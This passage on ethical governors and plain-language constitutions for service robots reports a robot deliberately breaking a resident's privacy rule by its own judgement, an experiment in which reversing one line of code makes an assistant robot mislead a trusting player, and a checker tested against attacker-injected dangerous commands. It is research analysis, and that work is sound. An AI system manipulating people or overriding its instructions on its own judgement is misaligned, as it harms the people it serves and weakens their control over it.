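The robot had enough time to save one of the two "humans". In the failed runs, it started towards one, detected that the other was also in danger, turned towards that one, and ran out of time to save either, a behaviour Winfield calls dithering. The engine started afresh every half-second and kept no record of the rescue it had begun, so nothing made the robot finish it. With only one "human", starting afresh helped, because it let the engine correct its predictions as the robots moved. The successful runs depended a good deal on chance. Because of small differences in starting position and timing, the engine sometimes detected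 danger to one "human" first, and in three runs the robot finished that rescue soon enough to reach the other as well.

The researchers could have added a rule for choosing between the two "humans", but they decided against it, partly because they wanted a balanced dilemma and partly because they thought such a rule should come from ethicists instead of engineers. The second reason is a good one for not letting engineers decide whether a child matters more than an adult, but a weaker one for leaving out any rule at all, since the two "humans" were identical and almost any way of choosing would have been better than saving neither. A reader of Winfield's blog quoted a passage from one of Isaac Asimov's novels in which robots facing an exact tie pick at random and then stick to their choice. Sticking to the choice is important because a robot that picked again every half-second would still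 dither.

According to Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield's group chose an ethics based on consequences because a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, whereas it is much harder to say how to simulate a duty or a virtue. A philosopher quoted in the article accepts that the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, but not that it can choose the right action overall. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) develops the approach into an "Ethical Layer" that can sit on top of different kinds of robot controller, and describes the layer as suited to consequence-based ethics.

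The method is easiest to apply to harms that depend on where people and objects are. In the museum, it could predict that a robot waiting at a doorway will block a wheelchair in four seconds. The harm would be hard to predict if the robot repeated a visitor's question about insulin, because it depends on who is listening and what they do with the information. A rule against repeating the question is easier to build and check than a prediction of that harm.

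### Enforcing SLEEC rules while the robot runs

De Sanctis and colleagues built their governor, SLEEC@run.time, to apply SLEEC rules, the "unless" rules from the previous section, to the robot in the rehabilitation centre. It performs runtime enforcement, which means monitoring a running system and correcting it when it has broken a rule or is about to break one.

The system works in a loop with three main parts. The monitor collects data from the robot's sensors and converts them into the conditions that appear in the rules. The enforcer determines which rule applies and what it requires. The executor translates that requirement into tasks for the robot. Suppose a patient stops after six of ten knee bends and has no pain. The monitor reports that the patient is not exercising and has done too few repetitions. The enforcer determines that the robot must encourage the patient, and the executor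 turns this into something for the robot to say. The robot's own software carries out the task, which takes priority over whatever the robot had planned.

Arkin's governor examines an action the robot proposes, whereas SLEEC@run.time examines the situation and adds an action if a rule requires one. SLEEC@run.time will therefore let a badly chosen action through unless somebody has written a rule for that situation. De Sanctis and colleagues class a situation as respectful of ethics when no rule applies, provided the rules are complete. But their rules do not cover pain during exercise, so SLEEC@run.time would do nothing for a patient exercising in pain.

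Because the rules run on a separate server, staff can load a new version without rewriting the robot's software or stopping the enforcer. Some ethical choices are still written into the code as numbers. For example, one rule depends on whether the room is "too warm", which the software defines as 26°C or above.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system on 750 cases. In each case they gave random values to the conditions, such as whether the patient was asleep or had low blood sugar, and worked out in advance which obligation the rules implied. The system produced the expected obligation in all 750 cases.

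However, the researchers simulated perception in all of these cases. The test program gave the monitor its conditions directly and simulated the robot's physical actions. They ran the tests on a small wheeled TurtleBot 4, partly because they did not want a real assistive robot's sensors to influence the simulated conditions. The result is good evidence that they translated their rules into software correctly, but it cannot show that the robot would recognise a sleeping patient.

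The test also cannot show that the rules are right. When a patient has stopped early with a painful knee and has not yet been encouraged, the software passes if it tells the robot to encourage the patient. It fails if it calls the nurse, even though that is probably what the patient needs.

### How long the checking takes

A governor that responds too slowly is useless, so De Sanctis and colleagues measured the delay between a condition changing and the robot receiving its obligation. The delay averaged 76.1 milliseconds and reached 104 at most. A guide robot moving at one metre per second would travel about 8 cm during the average delay and 10 cm during the longest. These delays are acceptable for deciding whether to encourage a patient, and probably for choosing where to wait in a museum, but the governor would be a poor substitute for a safety function that has to stop the robot before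 it hits a child.

Evaluating the ethical rules accounted for little of the delay, taking an average of 1.68 milliseconds out of 43.6 for the enforcer as a whole. Most of the rest was probably spent updating the enforcer's records and exchanging messages with the rule server. The test conditions were also favourable, because the rules ran on a powerful workstation near the robot, over a local network with a round trip of 3.4 milliseconds, and the simulated conditions needed no camera images to process. A real robot would have to recognise the situation first, and might also have to finish a movement before it could safely change what it was doing. The paper gives an average of 0.113 milliseconds for another 250 cases on a laptop, but this is presumably a slip for 0.113 seconds, because evaluating the rules alone took 1.68 milliseconds on the workstation.

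To test the effect of more rules, the team generated 110 artificial rule sets, each with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, counting the default response as a clause. They ran 50 cases on each set. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It stayed below 300 milliseconds for about half of the combinations, including some sets with around 300 clauses.

Real rule sets are much smaller. The rehabilitation robot's nine rules contain 23 clauses, and an artificial set of similar size took 3 milliseconds. The largest set the researchers compared, for a self-driving car, has 39 rules, and its artificial equivalent took 15 milliseconds. Speed is therefore unlikely to limit a museum with a few dozen rules. Troquard and colleagues proved that reasoning about SLEEC rules can become very slow, but an enforcer needs to evaluate the rules only for the current situation,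 where every condition is already settled as true or false.

De Sanctis and colleagues also tried the system on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics, using only the rule for a patient who stops exercising. ARI showed an exercise on its screen and, when the rule required it, asked how the patient wanted to continue. This shows that the software can control a real robot's speech and screen. The prototype lacked time limits, so it could not enforce the one-minute rest that the rule requires before the next exercise. The team presents the trial as a proof of concept and reports no success rate.

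### When the robot misreads the situation

Even a governor that applies its rules perfectly will make mistakes if the robot's perception is imperfect. Suppose the museum requires its robot to move aside and wait when it meets someone using a wheelchair or crutches. The rule applies in 40 of 1,000 encounters with visitors. The robot's detector finds 95% of these cases and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others.

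| | Rule applies | Rule does not apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moves aside | 38 | about 19 | about 57 |
| Robot carries on | 2 | about 941 | about 943 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The robot misses 2 of the 40 people the rule is meant to protect and moves aside needlessly about 19 times. A third of its interventions are therefore mistakes, even though the detector is right in almost 98% of encounters. The governor followed its rule in every case, so it would score perfectly on a test like the one with 750 cases.

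Rare situations make this worse. If the rule applied in only 4 of the 1,000 encounters, the same detector would find about 4 and raise about 20 false alarms, so more than four in five interventions would be unnecessary. Many of the situations that matter most to a museum, such as a lost child or a collapsed visitor, are rare.

The museum can usually make the detector more cautious, which reduces false alarms but misses more people, or more sensitive, which catches more people but raises more false alarms. The right setting depends on the consequences of a mistake, so choosing it is as much an ethical decision as writing the rule. If the robot only has to move aside, a false alarm wastes a few seconds, and 19 of them are acceptable if the robot misses fewer wheelchair users. If it has to call staff, 20 false alarms for every 4 real cases may teach them to ignore its calls.

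The average also doesn't show which people the robot misses. If the detector fails on one unusual type of powered wheelchair, the robot may block a visitor who uses one on every visit, while the museum still records an excellent success rate.

Rules with several nested conditions give the robot more chances to make a mistake. To call the nurse under the exercise rule, the software must establish that the patient has stopped, has done too few repetitions, and has a physical problem. It must also establish that the robot has already given encouragement, but it can check that in its own records. If it recognises each of the other three conditions correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right only 86% of the time. Among 40 patients who need the nurse under this rule, it would miss about 6, compared with 2 if it had to recognise only one condition. Because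 of how De Sanctis and colleagues order the clauses, the most serious response requires the robot to perceive the most conditions correctly.

In the Bristol experiments, the researchers avoided most of these problems by giving the robot accurate positions from an external camera system and telling it where the hole was. This was reasonable, since they wanted to test the consequence engine itself. But the robot's success in every run with one "human" is weak evidence that a robot could do the same in a crowded museum, where it would have to find both the hole and the person with its own sensors.

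### Turning an ethical robot against people

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) argue in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that building ethical robots also makes unethical ones easier to build, because a robot that can predict what will hurt someone can use that prediction to hurt them. They tested this with two 60 cm tall NAO robots in a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball.

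One robot played the human and the other her assistant. Two spots on the arena floor served as buttons, one correct and one incorrect. Only the assistant had information about which was which. As the player walked towards a button, the assistant's software inferred her goal from her direction. It then simulated five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. It assumed the player would always go where the assistant pointed.

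The software scored each predicted outcome by the distance *d* between the player's final position and the incorrect button, and did the same for the assistant:

> q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

When distances are measured in metres, someone who ends up on the incorrect button scores about 0.08, and someone a metre away from it scores almost 1. The ethical version of the assistant chose the action with the best score for the player. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the one line of code that determined whose score counted and how it affected the choice of action.

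| Version | What it maximises | Player heads for correct button | Player heads for incorrect button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Player's score | Does not interfere | Points to the correct button |
| Competitive | Its own score | Goes to the correct button itself | Goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | Player's score with a minus sign | Points to the incorrect button | Does nothing |

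The aggressive assistant gained nothing when the player lost. It used the same predictions as the ethical assistant, including the assumption that she would trust its advice, but it used them to make her lose.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider a technical defence against misuse, in which a robot would have to verify its ethical rules with a secure server and would shut down if the check failed. They doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and conclude that preventing misuse is beyond engineering and needs regulation and law. The check would also create a problem in public places, because a robot that lost its connection might shut down in a doorway. *Machine Ethics*, which Winfield co-wrote, still supports work on ethical robots but says that their decision-making must be guaranteed and protected against misuse before anyone uses them in the real world.

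Much of this machinery is not special to ethical robots, which weakens the objection but does not remove it. A guide robot already predicts where people will walk so that it can avoid them, and someone who wanted it to obstruct visitors could use those predictions without any ethical software. But the assistant in the shell game also represented what was good for the player, which an ordinary guide robot has much less need to do. A robot that can infer more about people's fears and weaknesses in order to protect them is also more useful to someone who wants to exploit them.

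Another reply is that some governors are harder to turn against people than others. Reversing the score in a consequence engine produces a robot that seeks out harm, but removing a simple prohibition, such as the one against stopping in front of the lift, only produces a robot that sometimes stops there. SLEEC rules fall somewhere in between. The dressing robot has to recognise when its user is undressed so that it can leave the curtains closed, and someone who edited the rule could make it open them then instead.

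The experiment may make manipulation look easier than it is, because the player was a robot programmed to obey every hint. A person who lost money twice on the assistant's advice would probably stop listening. Museum visitors are less protected, because most meet the guide robot only once and have no earlier advice to judge it by. A robot that sends them past the gift shop on the way to every exhibit could do so all day without anyone noticing a pattern.

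Designers can reduce the danger by giving a robot only the knowledge of people that its constraints require. To avoid blocking a wheelchair user, the museum's robot needs to detect the wheelchair and predict its path. It does not need to estimate how anxious or trusting the visitor is, and if designers leave that estimate out, nobody can use it against her by changing a line of code.

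## Conflicts between rules and between people

A governor's task is harder in a busy museum, where more than one rule or visitor may be involved at once. Two rules may require incompatible actions. If a visitor falls in a doorway, for example, one rule may require the guide robot to keep the doorway clear while another requires it to stay beside the visitor. Two people may also make competing claims, such as a man who wants help finding the lift and a mother whose child needs the toilet. The robot breaks no rule by serving either of them first. Someone may also order the robot to do something a rule forbids, as when a teenager tells it to follow a girl around the gallery.

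Designers can settle many clashes between rules in advance with a hedge clause because they know all the rules, but they cannot foresee which people will be present together. An order that a rule forbids poses no dilemma if the rule is sound, but the robot still has to recognise the order and refuse it appropriately.

### One robot and two visitors

Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026) address competing claims in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*. In their example, a robot in a shopping mall is guiding Alice, who has a small child with her and urgently needs a toilet. Bob, an elderly man, then asks it to take him to the pharmacy. Engineers have mostly treated such interruptions as a scheduling problem. Reichert and colleagues propose self-negotiation, in which the robot bargains with itself, taking each user's side in turn.

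Each user has an ethical profile, which ranks from 1 to 5 how much priority the user thinks the robot should give various groups of people.

| Give priority to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| People in a hurry | 3 | 3 |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| People made anxious by crowds | 3 | 1 |

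The robot also keeps a list of the conditions that apply to each user now. Alice has a small child and is in a hurry, and Bob is elderly. The negotiation works like this:

1. The interrupter's side makes the first offer, which consists of a goal and one condition.
2. The robot scores the offer with the other user's profile. It compares the result with the score that the same profile gives to all of that user's own conditions.
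3. If the offer scores higher, the other side accepts, and the robot serves the person who made the offer. Otherwise the sides swap roles, and each new offer reveals one more condition.
4. If a side has nothing more to reveal, the negotiation ends without agreement, and the robot applies a built-in rule such as first come, first served.

Bob interrupts, so his side goes first and reveals that he is elderly. In Alice's profile, being elderly scores 2 and her own two conditions score 4 + 3 = 7, so her side rejects the offer and reveals that she has a small child. In Bob's profile, having a small child scores 5 and being elderly scores 4, so his side accepts. The robot continues taking Alice to the toilet, and Bob waits.

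If Alice's side had revealed the hurry first, it would have scored 3 against Bob's 4. Bob's side would have had nothing left to reveal, and the negotiation would have ended without agreement. Alice would still have kept the robot, but only because she was there first.

The robot leaves its current user for someone who interrupts only if the current user's own profile ranks the interrupter's needs higher. Otherwise, it falls back on first come, first served. The most attractive feature of this method is that anyone who loses the robot, for example on the way to the toilet, loses it by their own standards.

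However, the method also penalises generous people. Suppose a mother ranks elderly people at 5 and people with small children at 1, and an elderly man does the opposite. Under these rankings, each would give way to the other, so the robot would serve whoever interrupted, because it considers that offer first. A user who ranks their own group at 5 and all the others at 1 would hardly ever give way. Reichert and colleagues point out that a user's ranks apply to everyone equally, so Bob cannot favour himself without favouring all elderly people. But he knows which group he belongs to when he fills in his profile. The researchers leave fully strategic behaviour to later work, although their robot would verify some claims of emergency, such as by scanning a boarding pass.

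To test the system, Reichert and colleagues invented ten users and worked out by hand who should get the robot in each of the 45 possible pairs, with each user in turn as the interrupter. The software, running a simulated TIAGo robot, gave the same result in all 90 cases. Like the 750 tests of SLEEC@run.time, this checks whether the software applies its rules correctly, not whether the rules are fair. Swapping the roles never changed who got the robot among these ten users, but the example of the two generous visitors shows that it can.

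The robot took about 1 second to decide in the simplest cases, and usually 1.4 to 1.6 seconds with 100 ranks per profile and every condition active. Starting the software that holds the interrupter's data took about a second of this time. The robot deletes the data once it no longer needs them. Two people waiting for an answer would probably not mind such a pause.

### Who decides what a stranger values

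Reichert and colleagues assume that users have registered through an app, but few museum visitors will do so before asking a robot for directions. They also allow a profile to start from "normative defaults" and adapt over time, but a single meeting provides little information for adapting it. In practice, the provider or the museum would decide which values the robot assumes a stranger holds.

A neutral default is hard to find. Suppose the museum gives strangers a 3 for every group, and Bob is a stranger. Alice's small child then scores 3, equal to Bob's own 3. A tie does not count as acceptance and Bob has nothing more to reveal, so the outcome depends on the order of arrival. When both visitors are strangers, their scores depend only on how many conditions each has, so a visitor who is in a hurry and dislikes crowds scores twice as much as one with a serious illness.

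Strangers are also at a disadvantage when their needs are not visible. A camera can detect a small child but not a heart condition. A registered user can declare the condition privately in the app, but a stranger would have to say it aloud in public. The negotiation leaves out bystanders who ask for nothing, such as a wheelchair user stuck behind Alice and the robot.

Fink, Maresch and Gartner (2023), in *Programmed to do good*, would object even if everyone had a carefully chosen profile. Drawing on Kant, they argue that adding up benefits to individuals can never justify a robot's choice between people. The robot should act only on a principle that one could want as a general law and that fits what the community has agreed in public discussion.

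Kant's test alone does not settle much in Alice and Bob's case, because one could want either "serve people with small children first" or "serve elderly people first" as a general law. The public would have to choose between them through discussion. For a museum, this suggests publishing a short order of priority, drawn up with visitors, instead of collecting private profiles. Such a list would treat strangers and regulars alike, and Bob could find out why he had to wait.

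### When following a rule does harm

Some rules usually work well but occasionally give a bad result. Ramanayake and Nallur (2023), in *Implementing Pro-Social Rule Bending in an Elder-Care Robot Environment*, try to handle these cases with pro-social rule bending, which means deliberately breaking a rule for someone's benefit. Their simulated robot follows an elderly resident around the house and records daily activities. The resident tells it not to follow them into the bathroom and then stays in there for a long time. The robot can wait outside, go in, or go to its charger.

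The robot's governor checks each action against the rules, then scores it for the resident's autonomy, the resident's wellbeing and the robot's availability, which depends on its battery. It looks up the most similar cases in a database of expert opinions, which an experienced elder-care practitioner checked. It also uses the robot's "character", a set of priorities that whoever sets up the robot can adjust. In the experiment, wellbeing had a priority of 9 out of 10 and autonomy 3. The governor strongly favours breaking a rule only when the expert opinions and the character both support it.

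Ramanayake and Nallur compared this robot with one that always follows the rules and one that adds up the scores. The table shows when each robot entered the bathroom while the resident was still on the way there, in minutes from the start of the simulation.

| Resident's visit | Always follows rules | Adds up scores | Bends rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts 10 minutes, the average | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
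| Never ends | Stays out | 135.5 | 21.5 |
| Lasts 20 minutes, nothing wrong | Stays out | Stays out | 21.5 |
| Resident has had three emergencies before | Stays out | 41 | 11.5 |

The rule-bending robot does far better than the others when the resident never comes out of the bathroom, but Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that it intrudes for no benefit when the resident is just slow. It goes in after roughly the average visit plus one standard deviation, or 15 minutes. If visit lengths follow a bell curve, about one in six visits lasts longer than that. A resident who used the bathroom six times a day could then expect the robot to come in about once a day.

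Ramanayake and Nallur count the last case as a success because the robot took the resident's history into account. But they list it as an ordinary 10-minute visit, so the resident did not need rescuing this time either. The listed length may be a mistake, since the robot that adds up scores went in long after a 10-minute visit would have ended.

The comparison puts the robot that always follows the rules at a disadvantage, because the researchers deliberately gave it an incomplete set. A hedge clause could make it enter after 15 minutes without any database. A human carer would knock first, which none of the three robots can do.

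Rule bending is more useful for exceptions nobody foresaw, but it makes the robot's behaviour harder to predict from its rules. Bystanders get less protection from a limit the robot may decide to break. A museum could, for example, let its robot bend the rules about where to wait but never the rule against recording children.

### Learning priorities from agreed cases

Ramanayake and Nallur's robot consults individual cases each time it makes a decision, whereas the machine ethicists Susan and Michael Anderson use cases to find a general principle. Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* describes the Andersons' approach as combining a set of duties with learning from experts' judgements about how to weigh them. The Andersons' program MedEthEx advises on medical dilemmas. Another, EthEl, deals with patients who refuse their medicine, where preventing harm conflicts with respecting autonomy.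 GenEth helps to discover principles in other fields.

Suppose the museum asks several ethicists about visitors who sit down on the floor and wave the robot away. They agree that the robot should leave a visitor who is tired or has a slight limp alone, but should call staff if the visitor is bleeding heavily. From these answers, software could infer that the robot should override a refusal only to prevent serious harm. It could then apply this principle to a visitor whose lips have turned blue, a case the ethicists never discussed. The museum could also publish the principle and let people criticise it, which is harder to do with a verdict based on the most similar past cases.

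The Andersons claim that MedEthEx found a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated explicitly before. Formosa and Ryan accept that people might have found it without the program.

The method depends on experts agreeing. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the Andersons themselves recommend keeping humans involved in decisions when people disagree about the ethics. Experts would probably agree about the bleeding visitor, but they may not agree on whether Alice or Bob should go first.

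### How a robot can say no

Robohub's *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'* (2016) gives everyday examples of orders that a robot should not simply follow. A preschooler tells a daycare robot to throw a ball out of the window, and a forgetful owner tells a robot to wash clothes that have just come out of the washer.

Briggs and Scheutz, in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, developed a mechanism that lets a robot reject an order and explain why. The robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, can do it now, is obliged by its role to obey this person, and can do it without violating a norm. If a check fails, the robot can give that as its reason. The teenager's order to follow a girl passes the first three checks, since a guide robot is good at following people, but fails the last because following her would violate a norm.

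IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* notes that the robot ignores orders that would cause it to harm itself, which reverses the order of two of Asimov's laws. In the demonstration, the robot refused to walk off the edge of a table until the person promised to catch it. Accepting such a promise is reasonable in a laboratory, but in a museum, a stranger who wants the robot to follow a girl could falsely claim to be her father.

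A robot's response can also be too mild. If two girls are in the gallery when the teenager gives his order, some dialogue software would ask which one he means before any other component had judged whether the robot should follow either of them. Jackson and Williams, in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, found in experiments that such questions can mislead people about the robot's moral intentions and weaken their perception of the norm. To prevent this, they propose in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* that the robot evaluate each possible meaning of an order before it replies.

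Harsh refusals cause different problems. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue that the more serious the violation, the more acceptable it is for a refusal to threaten the listener's "face", roughly their self-image and standing with others. In their experiment, when a refusal didn't match the seriousness of the violation, people judged it inappropriately polite, direct or harsh, and liked the robot less. Mott, Fanganello and Williams, in *What a Thing to Say!*, also report that people expect a robot to respond proportionately. The robot could tell a small child who asks for a ride, "I'm not built to carry people", but it should tell the teenager that following the girl would be wrong.

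In public places, a robot can reveal private information by explaining why it won't answer a question. If someone asks about a lost boy and the robot replies that it can't reveal what he said, it confirms that he spoke to it. A safer robot would give the same answer whether or not the boy had spoken to it.

### The argument against moral machines

A robot that weighs people's claims or decides when to break a rule resembles what philosophers call an artificial moral agent, a machine that reasons about ethics without human input at the time. The ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that nobody has given good enough reasons to build such machines. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

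1. A robot can work in morally charged situations without having a moral role.
2. If a robot might harm people, its makers can add safety features or restrict where people use it.
3. The other supposed benefits of moral machines, such as public trust and better decisions, are doubtful.
4. Calling a robot moral invites people to believe that it cares about them.
5. The burden of proof therefore lies with those who want moral machines, and companies should not sell robots that claim to reason ethically until they have met it.

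The conclusion is narrower than a ban on the whole field, because it lets academics continue their research.

For the first premise, van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of Corti, software that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. Lives are at stake, but Corti only advises the human operator, who makes the decision. In *Responses to a Critique*, Fabio Fossa replies that Corti is therefore not an autonomous agent. If a task requires moral judgement from a person, a machine that takes over the whole task must either take over that judgement or leave it out. This is a good reply, but a deployer can still choose to automate only part of the job. A museum can use a robot to guide visitors but leave decisions about lost children to its staff.

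The second premise is the most important for service robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that lift doors have sensors that stop them closing on people, and that nobody uses chainsaws in daycare centres. Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is not enough in three situations: when doing nothing allows harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, and when safety conflicts with a value such as autonomy. The Bristol robot that dithered between two "humans" was in the second situation. Formosa and Ryan add that a machine needs to make the moral decision itself only if handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

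Whether the premise holds depends on what counts as a safety feature. If the term means only a safety function, the premise is false, as the example of the visitor's insulin shows. If it covers every limit designers can build in, including erasing conversations, the premise is much more plausible, but it then already allows designers to build a good deal of ethics into the machine. Adam Poulsen, in the same set of replies, would combine the two. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls but locks them out when they are about to hit something.

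On the third premise, van Wynsberghe and Robbins see a contradiction in saying that robots need ethics because they are unpredictable and also that ethics will make people trust them. They also doubt that a machine could reliably prevent its own misuse. In their example, a woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car's breathalyser won't let it start. Formosa and Ryan use this example to support the opposite view, because the breathalyser fails her by applying a simple rule without considering the danger she is in. They also argue that a self-driving car could weigh moral considerations in an emergency that leaves a human driver no time to think. That argument is less relevant to a guide robot moving at walking pace.

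The Andersons accept much of the fourth premise. They think it is wrong to make vulnerable people believe that a robot has feelings for them, and they want a robot's designers and builders to take the blame for its unethical behaviour. But a robot can weigh someone's autonomy against possible harm without pretending to care, so the danger of deception is more a reason to change how companies present such robots than a reason not to build them.

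Winfield agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that robots with explicit ethics are not inevitable, and he is sceptical about using them in the real world. But in 2019 he called the pair's demand premature because nobody had begun to commercialise such robots.

Few of the papers in this debate take a firm side. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues reviewed ten papers published between 2017 and 2024 and found one openly in favour of developing such agents, two against and seven neutral. A single reviewer selected the papers, partly by following citations, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

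### A lost boy on the way to the lift

Suppose the museum's robot is leading an elderly man to the lift when it comes across a small boy crying alone. The man tells it to keep going. A robot with only safety functions would steer around the boy without injuring anyone and carry on. This is Formosa and Ryan's first situation, in which doing nothing allows harm.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that the robot needs a simple rule, not moral reasoning. When it finds a child who seems to be alone, it stops, calls staff and stays nearby. A person then takes over. The rule is easy to write and inspect, and a false alarm does little harm. If the boy is only sulking while his father looks at a painting, the father loses a minute or two.

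The more elaborate methods add little here. Self-negotiation would not begin, because the boy has no profile and has not asked for anything. A rule-bending robot might break its rule against leaving a visitor halfway, but a hedge clause could produce the same result more predictably. Ethicists would probably agree that the robot should call for help, so it has no difficult priority to learn.

The robot needs to refuse the man's order, but a mild refusal is enough, since he may not realise the boy is lost. It could say that it has called someone for the boy and will wait until they arrive, then tell the man how to reach the lift. User studies cited by Reichert and colleagues found that people accept an interruption more readily when the robot presents it as helping someone else.

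Suppose that staff need three minutes to arrive, the man says he feels faint, and the boy starts walking towards the stairs. Formosa and Ryan have a stronger case here, because the robot must choose between two people before anyone can take over. Designers could still decide in advance that it should follow the boy while calling for help for the man, or stay with the man while calling for help for the boy. Either rule would prevent hesitation, but neither would be right in every case. A robot that weighed the two dangers might choose better, provided it could tell how ill the man was and whether the boy would stop at the top of the stairs. Current evidence comes from simulations with hand-made profiles and perfect information, and it gives little reason to expect a robot to manage this.

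A written rule and nearby staff suit this museum better than a robot that reasons about ethics in general. The robot still needs an ethical constraint that goes beyond safety, as Formosa and Ryan maintain. This conclusion depends on staff being present. If the museum uses the robot to justify employing fewer gallery attendants, the robot will have to make more of these choices alone.

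## Plain-language rules for robots run by AI models

The rule for the lost boy tells the robot to stop and call staff when it finds a child who seems to be alone. For a robot without an AI model, a programmer has to turn "seems to be alone" into conditions that software can test, such as the child's height and the distance to the nearest adult. A robot that runs on an AI model can use the rule as written, which is a recent change. In 2009, roboticists explained that they could not build Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics into a machine because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?", as Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025).

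### From plans in words to movements

Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, were first used in robotics as planners. A person asked for something in everyday words, and the model listed the steps. Such a list can include steps the robot can't carry out. According to *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), Ahn and colleagues dealt with this in 2022 by tying the model's plans to the robot's actual abilities. Vision-language models added camera images to the text, and vision-language-action models convert images and words directly into movements. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind, introduced a model of this last kind.

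*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google's newest system, which divides the work between two models. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks to people, monitors the room and plans tasks lasting several minutes. An action model turns each step into motor commands. The reasoning model can also work with a robot's existing software. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a demonstration in which it used the navigation and arm controls of Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to fetch a snack. A museum's guide robot could use the reasoning model in the same way. If a visitor says her son is tired and wants to see the whale, the model could choose the route with the lift and pass the destination to the navigation software.

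The reasoning model takes its instructions as text, so the museum can add "do not wait in front of a lift" to them. But the software that moves the wheels receives only a destination, so it cannot detect when the reasoning model breaks this rule. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends connecting an action model both to a reasoning model, which interprets the situation, and to low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit force.

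Some researchers now run robots on general-purpose AI agents that nobody designed for robotics. *LEASH* (2026) attributes much of the recent interest to the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The paper describes these robots as slow, expensive to run and clumsy with their hands, and argues that their safety has received much less attention than their abilities.

### Harm that a force limit would miss

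A restaurant robot carries a bowl of curry to a table, stops at a safe distance and lets the diner take it. The curry contains ground peanuts, and the diner told the robot five minutes earlier that she is allergic to them. No limit on speed or force would prevent an allergic reaction here, because the robot's movements were already safe.

Semantic safety means avoiding harm that a robot can recognise only by understanding what objects, words and situations mean. Sermanet and colleagues give the peanut allergy as an example, along with putting a soft toy on a hot stove and pointing a knife at someone. They say that avoiding such hazards requires many common-sense constraints, which nobody could list in full. A coded rule could cover peanuts, but the restaurant would also need rules for shellfish, hot plates within a toddler's reach, and wine served to a twelve-year-old.

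An AI model already has some knowledge of all these cases, which is the main reason for giving it rules in sentences. But it would not infer from common sense that this restaurant thickens its curry with peanuts. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on AI models, concludes that general common sense is not enough in specialised settings. The restaurant has to supply an ingredient list and keep it up to date.

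Semantic safety overlaps with ethical constraints but does not cover all of them. Keeping a visitor's insulin private depends on what words mean, but a robot can keep a doorway clear by measuring the gap it leaves.

### How a constitution reaches the robot

A robot constitution is a list of plain-language rules given to an AI model that plans or controls a robot's actions. The name comes from Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and developers use the results to train it. Sermanet and colleagues use the rules more directly, by having the model read them each time it judges an action:

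1. The robot's software puts the whole constitution at the beginning of the text that it sends to the model.
2. It adds an image from the camera, a description of the robot's role and situation, and the instruction the robot is about to follow.
3. It asks whether the instruction violates the constitution.
4. The model answers true or false. It can also give a reason, the number of the rule, and a safer instruction.
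5. If the answer is true, the software blocks the instruction.

In one of the researchers' examples, a robot chef with a customer waiting is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, identified a violation of a rule about fire and electrical hazards and proposed turning off the stove first.

Staff can change a constitution by editing a text file, without retraining the model. They can also read it, which is harder to do with values a model learned in training.

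Sermanet and colleagues propose putting a separate "safety brain" between the planning model and the robot's body to check the planner's instructions, rather than having the planner check its own. It would work much like an ethical governor, with an AI model doing the checking. An attacker who got a dangerous command past the planner would then have to get it past the checker too. The researchers did not build this design and tested only the checker. They took seven dangerous driving commands, such as ignoring a stop sign, and assumed that an attacker had already made the planner issue them. With several of the constitutions, the checker rejected all seven. After the researchers improved its prompt, it also rejected all seven without a constitution, so the second check may have mattered more than the rules. With only seven cases, one different answer changes the score by 14 percentage points.

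### Writing rules from imagined accidents

The York team has stakeholders work out SLEEC rules by discussion. Sermanet and colleagues automate much of this work. They start with photographs of homes and offices, taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. A vision-language model suggests a worrying change, such as adding a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator edits the photograph to match. The vision-language model then invents several situations for the new picture, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each, and writes rules against the bad ones. The picture with the chainsaw led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

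This produces thousands of rules, many of them nearly identical. The most successful way to combine them was to go through the list and add a rule to the constitution only if it covered something new and did not conflict ethically with the others.

The rules still fail in exceptional cases, so the researchers have a language model amend them:

1. The model invents a situation in which following the rule would be wrong.
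2. It rewrites the rule to deal with that situation.
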